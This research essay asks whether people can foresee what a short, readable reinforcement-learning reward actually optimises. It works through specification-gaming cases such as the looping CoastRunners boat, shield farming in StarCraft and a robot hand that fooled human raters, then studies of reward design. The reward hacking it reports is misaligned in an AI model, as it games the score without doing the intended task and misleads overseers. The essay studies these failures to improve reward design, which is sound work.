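# Whether designers can foresee the optimum of a readable reward function

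## What a readable reward states and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, a scoring rule called the reward function assigns a number to the result, and a learning algorithm makes the actions that led to high numbers more likely in future. The reward function matters a great deal because nobody programs the agent to solve the task directly. Devidze (2024) explains in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that these numbers guide the agent's behaviour.

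Everything else that determines an action's consequences belongs to the environment: the physics or the rules of the game, the simulator's code, the sensors, the time limit. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each situation the agent can meet. One complete run is an episode, and the total reward over an episode is the return. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step it lies in the future, so rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on add up to r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …; with γ at 0.9, ten points twenty steps ahead count for about 1.2. The optimum is the policy with the highest expected return in a given environment, meaning the highest return averaged over any randomness in that environment. Several policies can tie for it. Training may not reach an optimum, since a learning algorithm can settle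 on a worse policy.

A readable reward function is distinct from the intended task, which is what the designer wants done. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods that use language models to write reward functions, gives the example of a robot that should pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The reward function adds three terms, for reaching the cube, lifting it and holding it. This reward is a proxy, a stand-in for a task that is hard to score or hard to learn from directly. The reaching term is a shaping term, which gives extra reward for intermediate progress to speed up learning.

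A behaviour can score well on a proxy without completing the task. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title term for behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Reward hacking is another name for this, and an exploit is one particular behaviour of this kind. Devidze repeats a textbook case in which a robot rewarded for collecting garbage can earn more by first creating garbage to collect.

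### The case for reading

A reward function is readable when it is short and plain enough that a person can say what every term measures and how much it contributes to the total. The cube reward is readable, and it is typical, since most reward functions written in Python are weighted sums like it. A neural network that scores behaviour is not readable, however accurate it may be, because nobody can read its weights and say what each one rewards.

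There is a reasonable argument that a designer who can read every term of a reward function can foresee its exploits. Any exploit must earn its reward through some term. If the terms are few and plain, the designer can take them one at a time, ask how an agent might earn reward from each without doing the task, and repair the reward function before training starts. The designer can't do this when the reward function is a neural network, because nobody can list its terms.

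Researchers who build interpretable rewards argue that they are easier to check than opaque ones. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2021) asked people to compare pairs of recorded runs, then fitted a decision tree to their preferences. The tree applies a few yes-or-no tests to quantities such as the distance to a goal, and each leaf has a fixed reward. They argue that opaque rewards make robustness and alignment harder to judge, and they offer the tree as a remedy. In a follow-up, *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) consider a tree of about 20 leaves small enough to interpret as a whole, and hope that such trees will make "more trustworthy and verifiable agent alignment" possible. Devidze also argues that structured, interpretable rewards are easier to analyse, verify and debug.

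Another line of work splits the reward into named components. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson et al., 2019) describes a strategy game where the components might be damage to enemies, which raises the reward, and damage to allies, which lowers it. The agent still maximises the sum, but a person can look at the components and see which trade-off lies behind a choice. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) treat the reward as a weighted sum of known features. Their method finds the weights that would hurt a given policy most, and they value the result because it shows people which aspects of the reward the policy is vulnerable to.

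Most of this, though, helps people diagnose a policy that already exists. The per-component charts in a decomposed reward show how much of each reward type a given policy can expect to collect. Liu and colleagues' worst-case weights are also worst for a particular policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) places the splitting of the reward before learning begins, but people then inspect how the agent values its actions. The claim about exploits goes further, because it depends on forecasting from the text alone.

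Bewley and Lecue built a reward tree from the preferences of 62 people for a task in which a simulated car had to reach a randomly placed goal. Some of the resulting policies reached the goal, but others made no move towards it and stayed in a narrow band around the car's starting line. The tree made the fault easy to locate. It gave the most reward for being close to the goal, as it should, but it also penalised leaving the band and, within the band, rewarded facing away from the goal. A careful reader might well have caught the reward for facing away before any training, because it is wrong on its face, and this counts in favour of readable rewards.

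But Bewley and Lecue examined the tree after the policies had gone wrong, and their explanation relies on a fact the tree doesn't contain. The car always starts facing right, so most successful runs in the data went straight ahead, and the fitting procedure assigned the credit to driving straight. Staying in the band was also not obviously the optimum, because the goal still gave the highest reward. The agent learned early to avoid the penalties, explored little afterwards, and mostly ended up with moderate rewards. Someone who had worked out the best policy under this tree might therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour.

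Their simulated moon lander is a stronger challenge to the claim, because the problem was something the reward left out. One tree gave high reward for a height near zero regardless of vertical speed, so the agent came down fast and crashed. Every term in that reward was clear, and being near the ground is part of landing, so a reader would have had to notice that speed was missing to foresee the crash. In a second run, with the same amount of feedback spread over more of the training, the tree gained a penalty for descending too fast and the landings became gentle.

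Visible flaws can also be harmless. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues examined a 17-leaf tree for a task of following another aircraft. The tree captured the true reward's altitude floor but not its ideal following distance of 20 units; the smallest distance in any of its rules was 43.3. It also contained features that the true reward does not use. Yet agents trained on the tree scored slightly better on the true reward than agents with direct access to that reward. So a person who reads a reward for faults can raise a false alarm as well as miss a crash, and cannot tell from the text alone whether they have done either.

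### Score, behaviour and actions

Someone who studies a reward before training might hope to predict how high the score will go, what kind of behaviour will earn it, or exactly which actions will. People who argue about whether exploits are predictable often switch between these three.

In chess, the reward can be +1 for a win. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) points out that a weak player can confidently predict that Garry Kasparov will beat an ordinary grandmaster while having no idea what Kasparov's next move will be. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving to the airport through an unfamiliar city can be sure of arriving without being able to predict a single turn. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains why the moves must be unpredictable. If the programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, could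 have predicted each of its moves, they could have played as well as it did by making those moves. The entry allows an exception for domains so simple and closed that people already know the best play.

It would be unfair to expect the designer of a reward to foresee exact actions, and surprising actions are often welcome. Krakovna and colleagues cite move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, a pivotal move that astonished Go experts. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, and the move helped it win.

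Designers need to foresee more than the score. The chess forecast is useful because a high score in chess means the intended task was done, so predicting the score also predicts success at the task. The passenger's confidence likewise depends on knowing where the driver wants to go. With a proxy reward, all anyone knows about the outcome is that its return will be high. A designer can correctly predict that a strong learning algorithm will score well on a boat-racing reward and still not know whether the boat will finish the race.

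The claim about readable rewards must therefore be about the kind of behaviour designers can foresee. A forecast should count as foresight only if it is definite enough to check. "The boat will go round and round the targets" meets that standard, but "the agent may find some loophole" does not, because it could safely be said of almost any proxy.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows how easily someone reading a reward function can miss the kind of behaviour it rewards. The paper examines a benchmark's humanoid rewards for walking and crawling. Of 67 learned policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and two members of the research team judged all 9 unnatural. To check that the learning algorithm was not the cause, the researchers scripted two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and these scored comparably. Two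 raters is a small number, and 75% of the benchmark's reward is not the optimum, but the scripted policies establish that the reward function itself gives a high score for rocking in place. The paper attributes this to task descriptions, which usually cover what to achieve but leave much of how to achieve it unstated.

### One reward, two environments

An example small enough to solve by hand shows what the text of a reward fixes and what it leaves open. It resembles CoastRunners, a racing game in which a trained boat circled to hit targets instead of finishing the race. Each of three targets gives 10 points. Crossing the finish line gives 50 and ends the episode, and the time limit is 200 steps. Suppose one lap past the three targets takes 10 steps, the run from there to the finish takes another 10, and later rewards count in full. Here are the returns of three policies, depending on whether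 a target comes back after the boat hits it.

| Policy | Targets do not return | Targets return every 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One lap, then finish | 80 | 80 |
| Circle for all 200 steps | 30 | 600 |
| Circle for 190 steps, then finish | 80 | 620 |

If the targets stay gone, the highest possible score is 80, which the boat gets by taking each target once and heading for the finish line. If they return, twenty laps score 600, but nineteen laps and the finish score 620 (570 plus 50), because the boat gains more by using its last ten steps to reach the line than to complete another lap. The reward is the same in both columns, so a designer could know it by heart and still not know which column applies.

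A designer who thinks of returning targets has foreseen the circling, which is most of what matters, but may still get the optimum wrong. A designer who expects the boat to circle forever might add a check that raises an alarm whenever the boat fails to finish. The best policy passes this check because it crosses the line at step 200, after nineteen unwanted laps.

Even in the harmless column, where targets do not return, a boat that waits until step 190 to finish scores 80, the same as a fast one. No term rewards speed, so both are optimal, and only discounting would distinguish them.

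Other facts about the environment also change the optimum. If the finish line is 20 steps away instead of 10, circling for 180 steps and then finishing scores 590, less than the 600 for never finishing. If the line is 10 steps away but the time limit is cut to 20 steps, the best policy is again to do one lap and then finish, even though the targets return. That scores 80, compared with 60 for two laps. An engineer who tested this reward in episodes that short would find nothing wrong with it.

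There is a compact way to write down why this happens. Liu and colleagues express the return as an average of the reward over situations and actions, weighted by how often the policy visits each one:

return = Σ μ(s, a) × R(s, a)

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and μ(s, a) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends doing so. Someone who reads the reward function learns every R but no μ, because the environment determines which combinations of visits are possible. In the boat example, counting visits instead of shares, the return is 10 per target hit plus 50 if the boat finishes. If targets don't reappear after being hit, the boat can get at most 3 hits and a finish. If they do reappear, it can choose between 60 hits without a finish and 57 hits with one. The optimum is the possible combination with the highest return, and finding it can be hard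 even for someone who knows the reward and the environment completely.

Forecasting the score has a modest use. If a designer calculates that the maximum score is 80 and a training run then scores 300, the designer will know that some belief about the environment was false.

Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment, along with the reward, as part of the task specification. They also observe that the assumptions that let an agent game a task are seldom deliberate. They are more likely to be details the designer never considered, such as whether a target comes back after a boat hits it.

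## Short rewards whose optimum surprised their designers

Machine learning researchers have long shared stories about details like this, and some have published collections of them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts, 16 of them new, of AI systems that surprised their builders. The nine cases below come from that paper and from older work. Each reward fits in a sentence or two, so anyone can compare its text with what happened.

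No account proves that the surprising behaviour was the optimum. In most, the agent found a way to score well without doing the task. This shows that the designers had misjudged the reward, but a stranger policy might have scored even higher.

The nine cases exclude any in which a neural network or a person did the scoring. Dharna and colleagues describe two such failures. A simulated robot hand trained on people's judgements of video clips hovered between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding it. A language model steered every story towards a wedding party because the network scoring its text for positive sentiment rated weddings very highly. Neither failure counts against the claim that reading a reward function reveals its exploits, because neither system had a readable one. Cases in which a language model earns reward by passing tests raise separate problems and are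 discussed later.

### Rewards an agent can collect again

The boat race behind the worked example is the best-known case. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), CoastRunners players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, and they had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The trained boat found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

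The text of this reward leaves out that the targets return and that three of them, in the lagoon, are close enough together for the boat to hit in one circle. Dharna and colleagues think a slightly different layout would probably have prevented the circling. The 20 percent figure compares the boat's score with the scores of people, who presumably wanted to win the race, and doesn't show how high the score can go.

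In an older case, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998). In the usual retelling, the agent earned reward for getting closer to the goal and received no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles near its starting point.

Suppose, for illustration, that the goal is 1,000 metres away and the agent earns 1 point for each metre it gets closer. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points. Riding in a circle 10 metres across earns about 10 points a lap, all on the half that heads towards the goal, so the total passes 1,000 on the 101st lap and keeps rising. If the agent also lost a point for each metre it moved away, every lap would total zero. The following year, a theorem about shaping terms generalised this fix.

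Even here, a designer could spot the missing penalty immediately and still not know whether it changed the optimum. Each metre of circling earns only about a third of a point on average, against a full point on the straight road. Circling therefore has the higher return only if the ride can last long enough and later rewards keep almost all their weight. Once rewards lose more than about 0.04 percent of their weight per metre, riding straight to the goal is better.

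In the StarCraft case, the agents earned points twice for damaging the same shield. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a benchmark of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each unit on one side. According to *Grounded Answers for Multi-agent Decision-making Problem through Generative World Model* (2024), the agents share points for damage to enemy units, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for killing them all. The benchmark's designers wanted the agents to coordinate their attacks and defeat the enemy quickly. But units of the Protoss race have shields, which regrow if nobody attacks the unit for a while (*Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game*, 2022). Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the trained agents would pass up killing a Protoss unit, let its shield recover, and then attack it again.

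A zealot, one kind of Protoss unit, has 50 shield points, so stripping its shield five extra times earns 250 points, more than the 210 in bonuses for killing the last enemy. The bonuses don't discourage this, because the agents can still collect them at the end. As with the boat that circles for 190 steps and then finishes, a team probably earns the highest return by stripping shields for as long as it can and winning just before time runs out.

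The benchmark also scales the rewards so that a perfect battle should total about 20. *SMAClite* (2023), which describes a lighter version of the benchmark, warns that returns can exceed 20 because health and shields regenerate. A total above 20 would therefore have been a sign that regeneration was adding to the reward.

Peter Whidden, whose account also appears in *AI Finds A Way*, trained an agent to play Pokemon Red and wanted it to explore the game's map. His program stored shrunken screen images and gave a reward whenever the current screen closely matched none of them. This worked well at first, and the agent soon left the starting room and went outdoors. Then it stayed in one part of the first town, where animated water, flowers and wandering characters kept producing screens that counted as new. Watching them was much easier than travelling to the next town. Nothing in the reward's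 text covers screens that change while the player stands still.

In all four cases, the designer rewarded an event that usually accompanies progress, such as a target hit or a new screen, but the environment allowed the event to happen again without any progress. Checking for this weakness in any reward that accrues along the way requires knowing the game.

### Conditions the designers took for granted

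*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes training a simulated robot arm to pick up one Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. An obvious reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, but an agent that never succeeds by chance learns nothing from it. After a million steps of experience, the standard version of the paper's learning algorithm had apparently made no progress on stacking, even when the brick started in the gripper. Designers usually add shaping terms, which reward partial progress, to avoid this problem.

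Krakovna and colleagues describe one such reward from this work. The designers wanted the red brick on top of the blue one, so they rewarded the agent more the higher the red brick's bottom face was, provided the arm was not touching it. The arm flipped the red brick over instead. If the two bricks are equally tall, the bottom face of an upside-down brick on the table is about as high as that of a brick stacked upright. Both outcomes then earn nearly the same reward, and flipping is far easier to learn.

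The designers seem to have anticipated one exploit and missed another. Without the condition about touching, the arm could have earned the reward by holding the brick in the air. Krakovna and colleagues note that a fuller description would require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. Both conditions are so obvious to a person picturing a stacked brick that they would be easy to leave out.

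The humanoid that moved without using its feet is a less direct example. Sumeet Batra's team trained a simulated humanoid on a standard benchmark where the goal is to move forward as fast as possible. Their algorithm searches for many ways of moving and sorts them by how much of the time each foot touches the ground. The episode usually ends if the torso drops too low, but the team removed that rule to see what would happen.

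The team told Dharna and colleagues that a foot-contact value of zero had seemed unreachable, since a walking robot has to put its feet down. Without the height rule, the robot fell over at once and pushed itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, and both feet scored close to zero. The team was exploring, and nobody claims that hip-gliding was the fastest gait, so this is weak evidence about the optimum. It is better evidence about designers' beliefs, because the team had a definite but false belief about what was impossible. The height rule determined when episodes ended, and most people would not think of it as part of the reward. The reward for moving forward was the same with and without it.

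### A score whose optimum the agents never reached

To win NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, a player must descend through more than 50 levels, fetch an amulet and climb back out. Winning is so rare that agents would learn nothing from a reward for it alone, so researchers commonly train them on the game's own score. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) describes the usual reward as the change in score at each step, where the score rises with depth reached, monsters killed, gold collected and objects identified. The paper still uses this reward for training, but it also reports a separate measure of progress because the score doesn't always track progress towards winning.

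*The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) introduced the score as a reward and recommends it as the best basis for comparing future methods, but calls it "questionable" whether the score is enough to train agents that solve the game. The first results gave little cause for alarm, since agents trained on the score with the monk character reached dungeon level 5.4 on average.

A public competition followed in 2021, with 483 registered entrants. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that some entries deliberately kept their characters on the top levels, away from dangerous monsters. The top three entries were programs that people had written by hand, and the best of them had a median score nearly three times that of the best entry with a neural network. Dharna and colleagues therefore overstate how much of this was learned when they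 describe agents that learned to camp on early levels and kill monsters there.

So at least some of the camping was a human plan, and it made sense under the competition's rules. The organisers ranked entries by number of ascensions and then by median score. Nobody came close to ascending, so the median decided the order. The game also assigned each entry a rotating set of characters, some of them weak, and keeping the weak ones alive on the upper levels kept the median up. But characters that don't explore run out of food, and Hambro and colleagues think this contributed to the many deaths by starvation.

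Camping was also far from optimal. The winning entry had a median score of 5,300, while human players averaged 6.98 million in a sample of 20,000 games in which they ascended (won the game). An agent that played NetHack superbly would therefore score far more by winning than by camping. A designer who had worked out the best policy under this reward might have concluded that the reward was fine, yet weaker players would still have camped near the entrance. To predict that, the designer would have needed to know how good the players were, which can't be learned from the reward or the rules of the game.

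### Help from outside the task

In two cases, agents got their reward through something the designers did not consider part of the task. One also involved StarCraft. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the same benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues about experiments without shaping terms, which presumably left only the reward for winning. The rewards went up, and the researchers thought training was going to plan. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents had left the area in which the benchmark's software let them control their units. Outside it, StarCraft's built-in computer player took over and was good enough to win the fights.

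A reward for winning a battle is about as plain as a reward can be. The designers wanted the agents to win by doing the fighting themselves. They couldn't have learned from the reward text that leaving the area would bring in a competent substitute, because that depended on how the benchmark's code connected to the game.

The other case involved real hardware. In 2002 Bird and Layzell designed an electronic circuit using an evolutionary algorithm, which randomly varies a set of designs and keeps those that score best. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, and they withheld capacitors, which normally set the timing. According to Dharna and colleagues, a circuit earned points for producing any measurable signal, for oscillating at close to 25,000 cycles per second, and for holding that frequency steady. The experimenters hoped that rewarding any signal would give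 evolution somewhere to start.

One circuit got a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. The tracks on the circuit board acted as an antenna, and the circuit amplified radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory instead of generating its own oscillation. The scoring rule sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, about 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the signals were stable enough over that time to score well.

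Two different oversights contributed to this result. Anyone who read the rule could have noticed that it rewarded amplifying noise, which the experimenters had arranged on purpose. But no reader would have learned about the neighbouring computers from the rule, or from the design of the experiment, because they were simply other equipment in the room.

### Which exploits a reader could have foreseen

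The table rates each case by what a careful person would have needed to predict the kind of behaviour that appeared. "Text alone" means the text of the reward plus ordinary knowledge of the things it names, such as what a brick is. "Known facts" are facts about the environment that the designers knew or could easily have looked up. "Search" means running an optimiser and watching what it does. All nine ratings are judgements, and the last column gives the main reason to doubt each one.

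| Case | Fact missing from the reward text | Foreseeable from | Main doubt about the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | The agent can retreat for free and advance again | Text alone | Heavier discounting makes the straight ride better |
| Lego brick | Turning a brick over raises its bottom face | Text alone | The rule about touching may have made the reward look safe |
| CoastRunners | Targets return, and one circle covers three of them | Text plus known facts | Few people would have studied the lagoon |
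| StarCraft shields | Shields regrow when attacks stop | Text plus known facts | The kill bonuses may have looked large enough |
| Pokemon flowers | Outdoor screens change while the player stands still | Text plus known facts | Only a trial shows whether the changes pass the novelty threshold |
| NetHack camping | Weak characters survive longer near the surface | Text plus known facts | A strong enough player would do better by winning |
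| Humanoid | A fall no longer ends the episode | Text plus known facts | Few would guess that hips alone could move it |
| StarCraft handover | A capable computer player takes over outside the boundary | Search | Someone who knew the benchmark's code might have guessed |
| Evolved radio | Nearby computers emit signals that the board can pick up | Search | The points for amplified noise were plain from the text |

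By these ratings, a reader who had only the text would have caught two of the nine exploits, and a reader who also knew the environment would have caught seven. The sample is too small and too unevenly selected for these proportions to mean much. Still, the missing fact in most of these cases was ordinary; for example, StarCraft players know that Protoss shields recharge.

Hindsight distorts the middle rating most. To someone who has heard about the boat, the returning targets are the obvious thing to check, but before training they were one of many facts about the game, along with the other boats, the collisions, the fires and the shape of the course. A rater who knows which fact mattered can't easily imagine not knowing it. The table also credits designers with facts they could have looked up, whether or not they would have thought to.

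The designers' surprise doesn't show that they couldn't have foreseen the behaviour. OpenAI's researchers say they assumed the score would reflect finishing the course, but they don't describe using the reward and a map of the course to look for a better strategy and failing to find one. Most of the other accounts don't describe such an attempt either. If nobody tried to work out the optimum, the case is little evidence of how hard that would have been.

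A few pieces of evidence that an optimum can be foreseen don't depend on hindsight. Some NetHack entrants decided in advance to stay near the surface to raise their median score, so people who know a game well can sometimes work out what its scoring favours. But they had prize money at stake and months to think, and designers rarely study their own rewards under that sort of pressure. Designers who had read earlier research would also have had good reason to ask whether known failures could happen again. The Pokemon agent's failure was already known as the "noisy TV" problem, in which agents that seek novelty get stuck on random changes. Years before the humanoid glided on its hips, a six-legged robot had turned itself upside down to move without its feet touching the ground.

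### What the catalogues leave out

Nearly all the examples above are known because somebody found them surprising enough to write down. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, started the best-known list in 2018, and her post *Specification gaming examples in AI* limits it to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". She gathered cases from existing lists and invited readers to send in more, and by 2020 the list had about 60. Joel Lehman and colleagues had crowdsourced similar stories from people who work on evolutionary algorithms. *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to that collection, prints its call for cases in which an AI system surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". The call included a sample to show the level of detail and "surprise factor" wanted.

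These cases prove that a short, clear reward can surprise competent people, but they don't show how often that happens, or whether clear rewards surprise people less often than opaque ones. Designers had nothing to submit to a catalogue if their reward worked, or if they noticed an exploit on paper and fixed the reward before training. Sixty failures would be alarming out of a hundred readable rewards and negligible out of a hundred thousand, and no catalogue records how many rewards people tried.

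Some of the papers that report these failures also report successes, which retellings leave out. Popov and colleagues also trained arms with a plain reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Once they let the algorithm make 40 updates for each step of experience, it found successful policies for grasping a brick after 300,000 steps and for stacking one already in the gripper after 200,000. Similarly, Randløv and Alstrøm present their paper as a solution to the bicycle problem.

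The catalogues also overlap. Krakovna and Lehman both co-wrote *AI Finds A Way*, and the boat race appears both there and in the account by Krakovna and colleagues, so repeated appearances of a story don't count as separate pieces of evidence. Details also change in the retelling. OpenAI lists CoastRunners among the games it trained on in connection with Universe, its software for training agents, while Dharna and colleagues place it in a well-known collection of Atari games. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward, whereas OpenAI describes them as the game's own score. Neither discrepancy changes the story's lesson, but the second makes it harder to establish exactly what text the designers had in front of them.

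The most serious gap is that almost no designer wrote down a prediction beforehand. Most accounts of what they expected are their own recollections, given after the agent had proved them wrong. The doubt in *The NetHack Learning Environment* is an exception, since it was published a year before the competition, but the paper doesn't predict what agents would do instead of winning. The StarCraft ceiling of 20 is closer to a checkable forecast, though it concerns the score rather than the behaviour. Batra's team had a precise belief about foot contact but reported it only afterwards. To learn how well people can foresee the optimum, someone would have to collect their forecasts before training the agents.

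### Finding the cause afterwards

These cases also offer some support for readable rewards, because people could identify the problem once they saw what the agent did. Whidden looked at the spot where his agent had stopped, saw the moving water and flowers, and raised the novelty threshold so that the animations no longer counted as new. The agent then explored the rest of the map. The StarCraft researchers patched the shield exploit and stopped the handover by changing what happened at the edge of the control area. In the Lego case, anyone who has seen the flipped brick can name the missing conditions.

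It makes sense that a short reward would help more with explaining a behaviour after training than with predicting it beforehand. Someone who has watched a boat circle in a lagoon only has to work out which of a few terms caused it, whereas before training they would have to consider every behaviour the environment allows. If the reward is a neural network, even explaining a behaviour that has been observed can end in a guess. Paul Christiano, whose team trained the model that wrote about weddings, could only suggest that a weak predictor of sentiment is more confident about weddings than about other happy events.

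Other cases complicate this comparison. Human opinion was the only reward for the hovering robot hand, yet its designers also found the problem and fixed it, by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. Conversely, a simple reward can produce behaviour that is hard to explain. Dharna and colleagues describe a system called PAIRED, in which one agent makes tasks harder or easier for two others and earns the difference between their scores, and few rewards are easier to read than that. In a robotics version, the task-making agent appeared to recognise the two learners, pushing one of them around and going easy on the other, and the researchers never fully worked out how it told them apart. A readable reward probably makes problems easier to diagnose, but the catalogues contain no fair test of this, and how easily people can watch the agent may matter just as much.

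Quick repairs can be incomplete. The account of the shield patch doesn't say what changed, and *SMAClite*, which warns that regeneration can push returns above 20, came out four years after the benchmark's release. Raising the novelty threshold stops the flowers from counting as new, but it may also exclude new places that look much like old ones. Someone also has to watch the agents to find the problem. In the handover case, rising rewards reassured the researchers until they watched the battles.

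Experience with one exploit doesn't necessarily help designers foresee the next. Bowen Baker's team at OpenAI trained two groups of agents to play hide-and-seek, rewarding one for staying hidden and the other for finding them. In an early version, the playing area had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers understood this at once, enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. The hiders later learned to push ramps through the new walls and out of the seekers' reach, and the seekers learned to ride on boxes to get over the hiders' defences.

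## How often designers misjudge a reward when someone measures it

In a direct test of foresight, researchers would show people a reward function and its environment, ask what kind of behaviour will score best, and then train agents to check the answers. None of the studies below does quite that. In most of them, people designed a reward, chose between two, or adjusted the weights in one, and the researchers judged the result by the agents or robot paths it produced. In the last two, language models wrote the rewards. But all the studies cover rewards that worked as well as rewards that failed, unlike the catalogues.

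### Judging one step at a time

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observed experts designing rewards under conditions meant to resemble their normal work. The experts typically set the reward for each situation and action separately, according to how good it was compared with the others. Booth and colleagues call this approach myopic and found that it led to rewards that specified the wrong task, because a learning algorithm maximises the total reward over an episode, and a worse episode can have a higher total even when the rewards rank single steps sensibly.

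Hungry-Thirsty, a small game for which practitioners struggled to design good rewards, shows how this can happen. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) describes a version on a four-by-four grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The designer wants the agent to spend as little time hungry as possible, but can only assign a reward to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

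Suppose a designer gives an agent 1 point for each step when it isn't hungry, 0.6 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and 0 when it is both hungry and thirsty. These numbers look reasonable, because the agent has to drink before it can eat, so some credit for not being thirsty should help it learn. But an agent that stands at the water and drinks forever collects 0.6 at every step and never eats. The table compares this with walking to the food, eating until thirsty and going back to drink. It assumes that there are no walls and that drinking always ends thirst.

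| Position of food and water | Time not hungry when going back and forth | Points per step, going back and forth | Points per step, staying at the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring corners, 3 steps apart | 53% | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Opposite corners, 6 steps apart | 34% | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The optimum is roughly what the designer wanted if the corners are adjacent, but if they are opposite, the best long-run policy is to starve next to the water. The ranking of the four situations is fine in both cases, but to know that 0.6 is too much, the designer would have to work out how long the walk takes and how often thirst interrupts it.

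Booth and colleagues also confirmed by computer experiment that a designer can overfit a reward to a learning algorithm, that is, adjust the reward until the algorithm behaves well with one group of settings. They saw signs of this in the experts' work. A designer who stops there has learned how the reward works with that algorithm but may know little about the reward's optimum. Another algorithm could learn nothing from the same reward, or could get closer to the optimum and behave worse.

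### Choosing between two rewards

Muslimani and colleagues came closer to testing a forecast. They asked 11 practitioners who had all done reinforcement learning research to compare pairs of reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty and choose the one in each pair that better matched the preferences of an expert in the task. Before choosing, the practitioners read the rules, took a short quiz on them, played the game, and watched clips of 12 episodes ranked by the expert. The researchers trained agents on each reward with three learning algorithms and counted a choice as correct if agents trained on the chosen reward did better at the real task.

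When participants had only the reward functions and the ranked clips, they chose correctly 65% of the time. Six of the 11 participants (55%) did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. One wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". Spending longer didn't seem to help, since six participants took more time without extra feedback than with it and still chose worse. However, three participants chose correctly every time.

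In the other conditions, participants also saw a score for each reward, which Muslimani and colleagues call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It measures how far a reward ranks episodes in the same order as a person does:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs of episodes that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only by the reward, and Y is the number tied only by the person. The result runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

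Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the alignment coefficient with a car that earns 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A fourth option is a gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the gamble ranks above staying parked under this reward, though most people would presumably prefer to stay parked. The reward's ranking agrees with theirs on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

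With this score, participants chose correctly 93% of the time, and they reported less mental effort. Accuracy was 95% when they also had a chart comparing the rankings. This suggests that their difficulty was mostly in adding up rewards over an episode, since the score does little beyond that addition. One participant likewise said that the clips already contained everything needed, but that working through them on paper would be hard and slow.

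The 65% is not a measure of practitioners' accuracy on ordinary rewards, because Muslimani and colleagues favoured pairs that differed in scale or that ranked situations by their immediate reward, which are likely to mislead people. A correct answer also depended partly on how fast the agents learned, so a participant who knew both optima could still have been marked wrong. The feedback was also unusually good, because the "expert" ranking came from the same measure of time without hunger that determined which choices were correct. Real designers rarely have such a measure.

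The coefficient can only compare episodes on the list. If the designer of the boat-racing reward had ranked 12 ordinary races, the reward might have produced the same ranking, and the comparison would not have revealed the problem of circling in the lagoon. Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied list, and got theirs from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry-Thirsty, 12 episodes gave much the same scores as 1,200, but that game has very few situations, so there is no reason to expect such a short list to be enough elsewhere.

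### Tuning eight weights

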